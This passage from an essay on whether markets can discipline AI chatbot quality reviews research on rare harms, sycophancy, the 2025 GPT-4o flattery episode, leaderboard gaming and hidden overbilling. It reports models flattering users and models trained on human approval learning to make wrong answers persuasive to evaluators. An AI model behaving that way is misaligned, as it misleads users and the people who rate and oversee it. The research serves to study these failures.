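The experiment does show that people can use a product repeatedly without getting feedback on it, and that advice can distort the standard people would use to judge it. In the second round, first guesses clustered around the number the algorithm had recommended in the first round. Similarly, someone who learns tax law from a chatbot will judge its next tax answer partly by what it has already taught her.

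People did better when they had both the explanation and the correct answers to learn from. The 2025 paper adds a group of 302 people who received both. They saw pictures that alternated between dots packed toward the center and dots spread evenly, and the algorithm was accurate on the evenly spread ones. They followed its advice more closely on those pictures, so they could to some extent tell good advice from bad.

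Other experiments suggest that people struggle to judge such products in advance and don't learn to do so quickly. *Overvaluing Algorithmic Advice* (Hanaki, Mao and colleagues, 2026) found that people paid more for stock forecasts from an algorithm than for those from financial experts or peers, although the algorithm's forecasts were no better. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) found that over ten rounds in a simulated market for AI systems, people learned only a little about when to rely on AI.

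### Harms too rare for one customer to see

Some failures are obvious when they happen but so rare that most customers never see one. Suppose a chatbot does something seriously harmful in one conversation out of 10,000, at random. The chance that a user sees this at least once in n conversations is 1 − 0.9999ⁿ. A user who has ten conversations a day has about a 9.5 percent chance of seeing it in the first 100 days, or 1,000 conversations. She would need about 30,000 conversations, or more than eight years, to have a 95 percent chance.

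She therefore learns very little from a clean record. Suppose a rival chatbot is ten times safer, and she initially thinks she is equally likely to have either one. The chance of getting through 1,000 conversations without harm is 99 percent with the safer chatbot and 90.5 percent with the more dangerous one. After 1,000 harmless conversations, she should raise her estimate of the chance that she has the safer one from 50 percent to only 52 percent. A user who does encounter the harmful behavior can't estimate much better how common it is. If she has the more dangerous chatbot and the behavior occurs once in her first 1,000 conversations, the rate she calculates from her own record will be ten times too high.

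A million such users have a billion conversations, which contain about 100,000 harmful cases. About 95,000 of the users meet at least one. Someone who could examine all the conversations could estimate the rate of harmful cases to within 1 percent of its true value, and could easily tell this product from the safer one, which would produce only about 10,000 cases in the same number of conversations. Large customers fall in between. An employer with 500 staff who had 1,000 conversations each could expect about 50 cases, enough to notice a problem if the staff reported them.

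A pooled record is useful only if someone can recognize the harm. If users recognized and reported one case in a hundred, a billion conversations would still yield about 1,000 reports. But to calculate the rate of harm from those reports, an outsider would need to know how many conversations took place and what share of cases users report. The company can count the conversations but may not publish the number. Users may never report a slightly slanted recommendation, although a researcher who compared thousands of answers might find the slant.

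The calculation also assumes that every conversation carries the same risk. If the harm occurs mostly when users are in a mental health crisis, other customers are even less likely to see it. Their good experience, though accurate for their own use, is then a poor guide to the danger the product poses to others.

### Qualities that the finished product does not reveal

Outsiders can sometimes check qualities that a customer cannot. A laboratory can find pesticide in a carrot that tastes normal, but it cannot tell from a piece of meat whether the farmer treated the animal well. In *The Quality of Audits*, Jahn, Schramm and Spiller (2004) call the second kind of quality a Potemkin attribute, meaning that neither the buyer nor an outside body can verify it by examining the finished product. The name refers to the sham villages that Prince Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.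 *Zur Glaubwürdigkeit von Zertifizierungssystemen*, a German paper by Jahn, Schramm and Spiller (2003), credits the idea partly to a 1991 article by Tietzel and Weber.

Customers can see neither pesticide residue nor how an animal was treated, but testing the product can reveal only the pesticide. A company that has spent heavily on advertising its carrots as pesticide-free will lose that investment if a rival or a consumer group publishes a bad test result, so customers can give some weight to the brand. No product test can expose a company that lies about how it treats its animals, so it can make the claim with almost no risk, and a producer who does treat animals well can't prove it through the product. According to Jahn and colleagues, someone has to inspect the whole chain of production instead. The German paper adds that consumers can judge the inspection only to a limited extent, so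 the resulting label is itself a Potemkin good to them.

AI systems have both kinds of hidden quality. Even if patients cannot judge a model's medical accuracy, an expert can test it with questions whose answers are known. What a company does with customers' stored conversations is a Potemkin attribute, because nothing in the chatbot's answers reveals it and someone would have to inspect the company to find out.

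Loyalty and safety are easy to check in some cases and hard in others. A tester can ask a shopping assistant about the same product with and without a sponsor's name attached and compare the answers. But if the developer had trained the assistant to favor the sponsor only in some unusual circumstance, the tester would have to find that circumstance by luck or obtain the training records. Still, testers can ask a model a million questions without damaging it, whereas a food laboratory uses up the samples it tests.

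### How AI differs from used cars and car repairs

An AI developer may not know how good its own product is, unlike the owner of a used car, who knows its faults, or a mechanic, who knows which repair a car needs. Biermann and colleagues (2022) leave open whether developers know this. Their dot counter illustrates how such ignorance can arise. It was accurate on one kind of picture and badly wrong on another, and a developer cannot foresee every input customers will supply.

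This ignorance probably leaves buyers worse off on balance. A developer cannot exploit knowledge it lacks, but customers also cannot get the truth by demanding that it disclose what it knows. A company that suspects bad news may even prefer not to look for it, and outsiders will find it harder to prove that a company failed to investigate than that it lied.

Selling the same model to millions of people helps buyers much more clearly. Every used car has its own history, so a buyer who finds a bad gearbox learns little that would help someone buying another car. Zhang and colleagues point out that an AI platform may not tailor its service to each customer as a doctor or mechanic does. A customer, journalist or researcher who finds a fault in a model can therefore warn everyone who uses it. But the fault also reaches all of those users, whereas a careless mechanic can damage only the cars he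 works on.

An AI company can also replace the model behind a product without telling anyone. This lets it fix a fault for all its customers at once, whereas a carmaker has to recall its cars. But it also makes past experience a poor guide to the current model. If a company changed its model every three months, a user with ten conversations a day would have about 900 with each version, far short of the 30,000 she would need for a good chance of encountering the rare harm. Without notice of the change, she wouldn't know which conversations were with the current version. Published reviews also go out of date when the model changes. Biermann and colleagues recommend telling people how past decisions turned out, but only where the conditions for those decisions have not fundamentally changed.

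Finally, an AI system, unlike a used car, can itself persuade its buyer to trust it, as a seller or a mechanic can. A careful user can ask a chatbot for its sources, for the best case against its answer, or for a way to test the answer, and any of these may give her something she can check. But if she cannot judge whether the system is honest about medicines, asking it whether its answer is reliable does not help, because the reply comes from the same system and she cannot judge the honesty of that reply either.

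Participants in the dot experiment followed a number given without any argument. A chatbot can add reasons, a friendly manner and a reply to every objection. A user may also come to trust it on subjects she knows and then keep trusting it on subjects she doesn't. The experiment offers some reassurance here, because people who saw the algorithm do well on evenly spread dots did not follow it more closely on the pictures where it failed. But they knew how the algorithm worked and saw the correct answer after every round, which chatbot users seldom do.

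## Can users tell a true and candid answer from a false or flattering one?

A chatbot user may fail to notice that an answer is false, as a patient might with a wrong drug dose. She may also prefer a bad answer to a good one, as a novelist might if told that her dull first chapter is gripping. A company gains nothing by supplying accuracy that users want but cannot recognize. When users prefer the worse answer, the company gains by supplying more of it, and better information about accuracy may not change that.

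### How often chatbots get things wrong

The best models rarely fail on questions that people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues at Google, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 such questions, and the top five answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. They averaged 86 percent when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of a question. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the leading model, from one of Google's rivals, scored 92.4 percent for getting questions right every time.

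Models differ a good deal in how often they guess at obscure facts instead of admitting that they don't know. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining, counting only the questions it didn't answer correctly. The firm reported a rate of 59 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). It reported 50 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026).

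These rates cover only the questions a model did not answer correctly, so they are not overall error rates, but they affect what customers notice. Suppose two chatbots each answer 80 out of 100 questions correctly. The first declines the other 20. The second answers 12 of the other 20 wrongly, which is roughly Astra's rate, and declines 8. To a user who can't spot the 12 wrong answers, the second chatbot looks more capable because it declines less often. The company that trained its model to decline rather than guess may therefore lose customers.

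Users discover some errors by acting on them, though often too late, as when a voter turns up on the wrong day. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (NPR, 2026) reports a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 14 percent of their answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. The error rate was one in ten for ChatGPT, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in three for Claude. Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit says it got comparable results on the website.

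Other errors stay hidden. The British consumer group Which? found that ChatGPT described travel insurance as mandatory for visits to the Schengen states, although the law doesn't require it for travelers who don't need a visa. Someone who believed this would buy a policy, take her trip and never learn that it had been optional. Some chatbots also gave advice about compensation for delays that Which? considered overly "airline-friendly", and a passenger who never claims does not find out what the airline owed her.

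Answers that change from day to day make it harder still to learn from experience. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and scored their answers to 22 of them (*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, 2026). Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehoods behind the more sensitive civic questions. But some presented old information as current, or gave rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. In a handful of cases, chatbots were clearly inconsistent. The charity's earlier trial, published in August (Full Fact, 2026), had less favorable results. Several models passed on misinformation about fake images and false claims, in some cases even after the charity had published its corrections. The Open Data Institute also found extremely high variance in models' answers about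 British public services.

Checking an answer tells a user less when the chatbot answers the same question inconsistently. Suppose it is right every time on half of her questions and seven times out of ten on each of the others. If she checks one answer and finds it right, the chance that the chatbot always gets that question right rises from 50 percent to only 59 percent. Five right answers in a row to the same question would raise it to 86 percent, but hardly anyone asks the same question five times.

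### Judging an answer by how it reads

A user who doesn't look up the answer has to judge it by its wording. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how well people do this. Their 301 participants saw questions with a language model's answers and explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. Most had no special knowledge of the subjects, and those given trivia questions were told not to look anything up.

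With the models' ordinary explanations, participants were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. If one right and one wrong answer are drawn at random, participants gave the right one the higher probability about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The models' internal probabilities for their own answers were higher for the right one 75 to 78 percent of the time. These probabilities therefore contained useful information about the models' reliability that the explanations left out.

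Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Participants trusted an explanation of around 100 words more than a short one, and a short one more than a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]."

People responded sensibly to expressions of doubt, rating answers that began "I am not sure" much lower than those that began "I am sure." When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases where this wording matched the model's internal confidence, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But their own answers to the questions did not improve, because they could know that the model was probably wrong without knowing the right answer.

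This is fairly good news for the market view, since it means users can make use of candor when they get it. But they have to rely on the seller to supply it. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that commercial models are still overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, though they are underconfident on the easiest ones. A model's confidence is therefore most likely to mislead users on hard questions, where they most need it to be accurate.

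The experiment by Steyvers and colleagues probably exaggerates the danger in everyday use. They chose many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models got only 50 to 63 percent right. They also used models that are now old. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but people may check their answers less.

Errors in medical advice can do serious harm. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, showed 300 people answers to medical questions. Some answers came from doctors on a health website and others from a language model. Physicians had sorted the model's answers into accurate and inaccurate ones. Participants could not reliably tell which answers came from doctors. They rated even the inaccurate AI answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors' answers, and said they were likely to follow the inaccurate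 advice.

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of symptoms and asked them what might be wrong and how urgently to seek help. On their own, the three language models tested identified a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases. People who consulted the same models identified one in fewer than 34.5 percent, no better than a control group who used whatever they would normally use at home. Users often left out important symptoms, but the models also tended to suggest several conditions, some right and some wrong, and users had trouble picking out the right ones. A model's score on a medical exam is therefore a poor guide to how much it will help a particular patient.

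People also defer to machines. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* reports the Open Data Institute's explanation that users follow bad automated advice because they overlook signs of error or consider the system's judgment better than their own. Deferring is often reasonable, since someone who knows little about tax will usually do better following a good chatbot than guessing. But it also means few users will catch the chatbot's mistakes and complain.

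Training can make those mistakes harder to catch. Companies commonly use human ratings to train their models to give answers that people approve of. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people 3 to 10 minutes to evaluate answers that a model produced before or after such training. The training did not make the model more accurate, but evaluators became about 24 percentage points more likely to accept its wrong answers on a reading test, and 18 points more likely on programming problems. Nobody had trained the model to deceive, but in learning to earn approval, it learned to make some wrong answers persuasive.

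Wolitzky assumes that better products tend to make better impressions. But if companies train their products on those impressions, a good impression may become weaker evidence of a good product.

### When people like the flattering answer better

Sycophancy means telling users what pleases them at the expense of what is true or good for them. Researchers noticed early that human ratings encourage it. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) examined the kind of data companies use in training, in which people choose between two answers. People were more likely to choose an answer if it matched the user's views, and they sometimes chose a well-written flattering answer over a correct one.

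The best-known experiments since then concern advice about personal conflicts. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 leading models took the user's side, using 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post selected, but the models sided with the writer 51 percent of the time on average.

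Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four such quarrels and read a reply that either supported them or told them they were wrong. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI system for eight turns. The researchers had told the system to treat the participant's actions as either justified or unjustified. The table shows how much the supportive version changed people's average ratings, compared with the critical one.

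| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined conflict, reply labeled as human or AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Real conflict, live conversation | 800 | +25% | −10% |

These effects did not change significantly when the reply had a warmer tone or when people believed a human had written it. People who thought an AI had written it trusted it less and thought it was lower in quality, but it influenced them just as much.

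Participants preferred the supportive version in every experiment. They rated its answers 9 to 15 percent higher in quality. In the live conversations they also trusted its competence 8 percent more and its integrity 9 percent more, and were 13 percent more willing to use it again for similar questions. Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem, because users return for the same feature that harms them.

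That conclusion depends partly on the comparison. The other version disapproved of whatever the participant had done instead of giving a balanced opinion, and many people would dislike that even if they valued candor. In the live experiment, nobody knew who had been in the right, so a participant who left more convinced that he was right may have been correct.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues had 500 people talk briefly with three unlabeled AI systems: one that agreed with them, a neutral one that presented several perspectives, and one that challenged them. Even with the neutral option available, 54.6 percent said they would most like to continue talking to the system that agreed, compared with the third expected if everyone had chosen at random. Nearly half chose one of the other two.

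More recently, *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of one model, GPT-5.4-mini, that differed in their instructions. The "objective" version put accuracy ahead of agreement while remaining respectful, two others were mildly and strongly sycophantic, and the baseline had no special instructions. All four did equally well on a general knowledge test. But when a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer, the objective version ended up with the right answer 81.9 percent of the time, compared with 59.6 percent for the baseline and 8.7 percent for the strongly sycophantic version.

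In the first of two experiments with people, 200 participants each talked to one of these versions about topics such as a four-day working week. On five-point scales, they gave the objective version an average of 3.73 for trust and 3.76 for satisfaction, compared with 4.26 and 4.41 for the baseline. A company that made its model harder to push into error would therefore have received worse reviews.

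Naveed and Fain point out that participants did not knowingly prefer wrong answers. The topics were matters of opinion, and participants did not see how the versions had performed on the accuracy tests. They may also have disliked how the objective version expressed disagreement, in which case a more tactful model could be both accurate and popular. The two sycophantic versions were no more popular than the baseline, which suggests that companies have little reason to add flattery beyond a certain point. But the baseline was already quite agreeable, endorsing users' stated views 72 to 80 percent of the time on tests where a neutral model would do so half the time.

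In the second experiment, 198 people used the versions to get feedback on emails they had written. Their final emails were about equally good whichever version they used. Sycophancy may do little harm on an easy task like this.

### The GPT-4o episode

Training a model directly on user approval can make it flatter users, as OpenAI found in 2025. On April 25 it released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. Within days, users posted examples of extravagant flattery, including praise for a plainly silly business idea and support for someone who had stopped taking medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

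The company explained what had happened in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy*, published on May 2. It had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Before the release, the results of its standard tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and it released the update.

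This episode supports both sides of the argument about market discipline. Public complaints forced a correction within days, faster than any regulator could have acted. But the users in the trial had not warned the company, and their approval helped persuade it to release the update. People complained once the flattery was absurd enough to recognize and they could compare examples online. Milder flattery might have kept earning good ratings without anyone objecting.

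On August 7, 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with GPT-5, which it described as less sycophantic. Many users protested, and some said they felt they had lost a friend. Within about a day, the company promised to restore paying subscribers' access to the old model. In January 2026 it announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, saying that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. Users protested again. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so 0.1 percent could still mean several hundred thousand people, and free users could no longer choose GPT-4o.

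Some protesters had reasons other than flattery for wanting GPT-4o back, such as how it wrote or the routines they had built around it, and they were not asking for the April version. Still, many of them must have known by then that GPT-4o had a reputation for flattery.

### Rankings built on users' votes

Customers who can't judge a chatbot themselves might look at how other users rate it. The best-known such ranking is Chatbot Arena, which researchers at Berkeley started in 2023 and later turned into a company. A visitor types in a question, sees answers from two models and votes for the better one. The models are anonymous, so brand names cannot sway voters. The operators calculate each model's score from millions of these votes.

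Pooling votes cancels out individual quirks, but it does not correct a mistake that most voters share. Suppose model A is right 95 percent of the time and model B 85 percent, but B has a more pleasing manner, so 55 percent of voters choose it when they see no difference in accuracy. If voters notice the error in only a quarter of the cases where only one model is wrong, B wins about 53.5 percent of the votes, although it is wrong three times as often as A. More votes would make the ranking more precise but leave B ahead. If voters noticed every such error, A would win with about 51 percent.

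To try to separate substance from style, the operators introduced a ranking in August 2024 that adjusts statistically for the length and formatting of answers, and made it the default in 2025. This should help with people's tendency to trust long answers, which Steyvers and colleagues found. It does not help if voters favor a model because it agrees with them, or if they cannot tell that a short, plain answer is wrong.

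Companies can also influence their own scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) showed that some developers had tested many private versions of a model on the site and published only the best result. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. If all 27 had been equally good and the random error in each score had a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score would have been about 20 points too high on average, through luck alone.

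Singh and colleagues also found that some companies received far more data from Arena than others did. They estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the data, while 83 models with openly available weights had shared about 30 percent. A company can use this data to train a model for the kinds of questions that Arena's visitors ask. Arena's operators disputed parts of the analysis and said any developer could submit more models.

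Llama 4 became the clearest example of a ranking that did not match the product. Meta entered a version tuned for conversation, which reached second place. When the operators tested the version Meta had released, it ranked around 32nd. A customer who chose Llama 4 for its rank would have received a different model from the one people had voted for. The operators said Meta should have made the difference clearer, and they revised their policies.

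Even an honestly run ranking of this kind measures only which answer people like better just after reading it. That is useful to someone choosing a chatbot for its writing style, but it is much weaker evidence about the quality of medical advice, because voters are as poorly placed as the customer to judge it.

### Do users who choose warmth get what they want?

A defender of consumer choice might reply that much of this is not a failure. Someone who has quarreled with her sister may want sympathy that evening and advice the next morning, and a chatbot that sympathizes that evening has given her what she asked for. Researchers would be presumptuous to overrule her because they would have chosen a sterner answer.

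The choice experiment partly supports this. Ibrahim and colleagues report that people who picked the agreeable system tended to say it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to. Those who picked the challenging system were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. So at least some participants seem to have known what they were choosing.

But many people who receive flattery mistake it for an impartial opinion. Cheng and colleagues found that participants often called the supportive AI "objective," "fair" or "honest." An earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), reports that people mentioned objectivity about as often when the AI flattered them as when it criticized them. People who thought the adviser was objective were also more strongly influenced by it. Unlike someone who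 knowingly seeks sympathy, a person who asks for a fair judgment and gets sympathy hasn't received what she wanted.

Flattery may also harm users in ways they don't connect with the chatbot. In another of their studies, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those who regularly discussed personal matters with the agreeable system felt better after the conversations, and found them more helpful, than those who used the neutral one. But they also reported slightly less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions, 5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale. The difference is small, and it needs confirmation because the researchers had planned this measure as exploratory. If it is real, users would be unlikely to notice it, and even less likely to trace it to the chatbot.

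The reply would be stronger if people still preferred flattery after learning that it was flattery. Cheng and colleagues suggested in 2025 that they might not, just as people lose trust in a friend whose praise turns out to be insincere. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing this. In the study, 2,610 people talked to a sycophantic AI about a real conflict. Some saw no label, and others saw one of three banners throughout the conversation. The first said only that the chatbot was an AI, the second added that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong," and the third also warned of harm to relationships and well-being.

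The plain AI label had no detectable effect. The two stronger warnings reduced trust, perceived objectivity and willingness to return, but only by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. With a fall of 0.15, the average person who saw a warning would be about as willing to return as someone at the 44th percentile of those who saw none. The warnings did not detectably change the chatbot's influence on how far people thought they were in the right or how willing they were to make amends, although a small effect is possible.

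This is only a partial test of informed preference. The banners said that the chatbot might flatter people, not that it was flattering this particular user, and people can easily assume that such a warning applies to someone else. Participants also had no candid alternative to switch to, and they rated the AI before the researchers told them it had been instructed to take their side. A better experiment would disclose those instructions first and then let people choose between the same AI and a neutral one.

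For now, the evidence suggests that a general warning slightly weakens users' preference for flattery but doesn't remove it. The user campaign to keep GPT-4o suggests that some people would still prefer flattery even if they were fully informed. The number of such people matters for the market, because companies will find it worth serving them even if most customers prefer candor.

A user who wants candor can check for flattery by describing her quarrel again in a new conversation, from the other person's side, and seeing whether the chatbot changes its verdict. Naveed and Fain did this with 1,591 conflicts. The strongly sycophantic version told both sides that they were not in the wrong in 63 percent of cases, the baseline in 25 percent and the objective version in 19 percent. A single consistent verdict is weak evidence of candor, since even the strongly sycophantic version avoided this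 contradiction more than a third of the time. But by trying several quarrels, she could learn quite a lot about how much her chatbot flatters, even without knowing who was right in any of them.

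## Can customers tell whether they got the model they paid for?

A customer who tests a chatbot for flattery learns something about the model that answered her, but she has to take the seller's word for which model that was. If she pays by use, she also relies on the seller to report how much work the model did. A mechanic can likewise fit a cheaper part than the one on the bill, or charge for work he never did. In one respect these questions are easier than whether an answer was candid, because each has a definite answer, though only the provider could look it up.

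### Paying by the token

Most chatbot subscribers pay a flat monthly fee, but developers usually pay for each token, a unit of text the model processes, often a word or part of a word. The provider counts the tokens and bills for them.

Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, show how a provider could abuse this arrangement:

1. A customer asks for the oldest city in the world.
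2. The model generates "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus".
3. The same word can also consist of four tokens, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", so the provider reports four.
4. The customer receives exactly the word she would have received anyway, and pays twice as much for it.

At $10 per million tokens, a million such answers would cost $20 if the provider reported them honestly and $40 if it did not.

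One remedy is to require providers to disclose the probability the model assigned to each token. Models commonly pick the next token from a shortlist of the likeliest ones, so a customer could challenge any bill that included a token from outside the shortlist. Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that finding the split with the most tokens that would pass this check is, in general, too hard to compute in a reasonable time. But a provider can still overcharge by reporting a split slightly longer than the true one. In their experiments with a small Llama model, a simple procedure inflated the token count by up to 11.2 percent when the shortlist covered 99 percent of the probability. The figure fell to 1.8 percent when it covered 95 percent, and to 0.28 percent when it covered 90 percent. These tests used a setting that makes the model's choice of words unusually varied, which makes overcharging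 easier. Disclosure would therefore considerably limit this kind of overcharging but not end it.

Competition may make the problem worse. Suppose a new provider offers the same model for 20 percent less per token but reports 25 percent more tokens. Its customers pay what they would have paid elsewhere (0.8 × 1.25 = 1), but its lower listed price attracts people who compare prices. They can check the price per token but not the number of tokens, so they can only partly check even the price, which seemed the easiest quality to judge.

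Charging by the character removes the incentive. "Damascus" has eight letters however the provider splits it into tokens. If tokens average four characters, $10 per million tokens corresponds to $2.50 per million characters, and the million answers cost $20 whatever the provider reports. Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that, among pricing schemes that add up a price for each token, only those that charge by the character remove the incentive.

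The provider's costs still depend on tokens, so it would earn more on some answers than others. In the experiments, it made a profit on 92 to 94 percent of the small Llama model's answers. The losses came from text with few characters per token, such as answers in languages other than English. Charging by the character also doesn't stop a provider from making its model wordier, although the customer can at least see that an answer is too long.

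Artola Velasco and colleagues show that providers could cheat in this way, but they don't show that any provider does. Customers also have some protection when several providers sell the same model. A customer could send the same thousand questions to two of them and compare the tokens billed per character, and a steady gap of 11 percent would be hard to explain.

### Reasoning that the customer never sees

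That comparison works only for text the customer receives. Many models now reason at length before they answer, and companies charge for the reasoning without showing it. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models*, customers cannot see the reasoning tokens but pay for them as output. Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking* explains that customers get at most a summary of the reasoning but pay for all of it, so the number of tokens billed does not match what they see. On many recent Claude models, customers get the summary only if they ask for it.

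Hidden reasoning tokens can make up most of the bill. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) gives an example in which a model used 2,624 reasoning tokens to produce a 326-token answer, so the customer could see only about 11 percent of the output she paid for.

*Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) distinguishes two ways a provider can inflate a bill for hidden reasoning. It can report more reasoning than the model did, which is overcharging. It can also pad the reasoning with material that adds nothing to the answer, which is closer to overtreatment because the model does the extra work. Charging by the character prevents neither, because the customer cannot count characters she does not see.

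Companies have reason to hide the full reasoning, since competitors could use it to train their own models. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to check the bill without revealing the reasoning. *CoIn* (2025) proposes that the provider supply a coded record of the hidden tokens. A customer can check samples of the record to confirm the count, and a second test checks for filler. *Predictive Auditing* instead estimates from the question and the answer how much reasoning the model should have needed. But *Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that no audit can guarantee an honest bill if its evidence comes from the provider.

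### Selling a cheaper model under a better one's name

A provider can also charge the right price for the wrong model. It might answer with a smaller model than the one advertised, or with a compressed version, which stores the model's numbers less precisely and so needs less memory and computing power. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, point out that a provider might do this to save money, or simply because the model a customer requested is overloaded. They examined the main ways an outsider could find out:

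| Test | What it can detect | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Train software to recognize each model's style | A different model (about 98% accuracy in earlier work), or a different size of the same model (about 80%) | Does no better than guessing on compressed versions |
| Ask the model what it is | Usually its family and developer | Models rarely know their own size or compression, and a hidden instruction can make them give a false name |
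| Compare many answers statistically with those of a genuine copy | Some compressed versions of large models | Does no better than chance if the provider substitutes in only a fifth of cases |
| Give it a standard exam | A much weaker model | Compressed versions often score about the same, and a provider can send exam questions to the genuine model |
| Compare the probabilities it gives each token with a genuine copy's | Even compression | Many providers do not release enough of these probabilities, and outsiders have no copy of a proprietary model |

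Compression is hard to detect partly because it often does little harm. On a broad test of knowledge, the large version of Llama 3 scored 78.2 percent and its compressed version 77.8 percent. A customer who received the compressed version lost very little, although the provider kept the savings. But when the smaller version of Llama 3 was compressed, its score on a mathematics exam fell from 20.4 to 15.2 percent. It lost a quarter of its correct answers, yet a customer who used it to summarize emails might never notice.

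### Audits of resellers

Many developers buy access to models from resellers, which may charge less than the models' makers or operate in countries where the makers don't sell. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 unofficial resellers whose services appeared in 187 research papers. They tested eight models at each of three popular resellers, 24 services in all. Their main method was a "fingerprint" test, which sends a model a set of questions and finds the known model with the most similar answers.

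Eleven of the 24 services failed because their answers most resembled those of a different model. Another three matched the right model most closely but still differed from it substantially. When the researchers tested the method on services whose true model they knew, it wrongly flagged 3 percent of the honest ones and missed 5 percent of the substitutions. At that 3 percent rate, 24 honest services would produce less than one false alarm on average, so chance is unlikely to explain eleven failures.

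Greed does not explain all of the failures either. What two resellers sold as GPT-5 most resembled a small, freely available model, as would be expected if they were cheating to save money. But in four of the eleven cases, the closest match was a larger or newer model than the one advertised, and carelessness may account for some of these. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues stress that a failed test does not establish what the reseller intended.

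The resellers also did much worse on some exams. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.8 percent of a set of medical questions correctly when the researchers bought it from Google, but about 37 percent at each of the three resellers. The fingerprint test had identified the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three, so a customer who checked only the model's identity would have missed the largest drop in quality in the study. The cause of the drop is unknown.

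Quality checks alone can also mislead a customer. The model one reseller sold as GPT-4o mini most resembled Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. On difficult science questions, Qwen scored 42.9 percent and the genuine GPT-4o mini 44.6 percent, so a customer who tested only those questions would have been satisfied. On competition mathematics, Qwen scored 3.3 percent and the genuine GPT-4o mini 14.4 percent.

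Many of these resellers' customers were AI researchers, who are about as well equipped to test a model as any buyer. If informed buyers protect other customers in any market, one would expect them to do so in this one. But testing took time and money, and the resellers were convenient.

Testing has since become very cheap. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit that relies on how models pick random numbers. Each model picks some numbers more often than others, and the pattern differs between models. The audit sends five such questions 50 times each and compares the answers with a stored record of answers from a trusted source, usually the model's maker. For the four models whose costs the researchers calculated, the 250 requests cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents, and creating the stored record cost less than a dollar. For these four,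 the audit was correct more than 99.5 percent of the time, averaged over honest service and 15 possible substitutes.

In simulations, the method could also estimate how often a reseller substituted another model. When half the answers came from the substitute, the estimate was typically off by about 6 percentage points with 250 requests and by less than 2 with 2,500.

A developer could run this audit every day for under $1.50 a month but would have to interpret the results with care. The test has a false alarm rate of about 5 percent, so an honest reseller would fail it once or twice a month. A reseller that supplied the right model with different settings or extra instructions could fail far more often. When the researchers made large changes of this kind to GPT-6 Sol, it failed every time. A dishonest reseller that learned to recognize the audit questions could send them to the genuine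 model and everything else to a cheaper one. The 16 models tested were all distinct, so the results do not show whether the method would catch a compressed copy of the genuine model.

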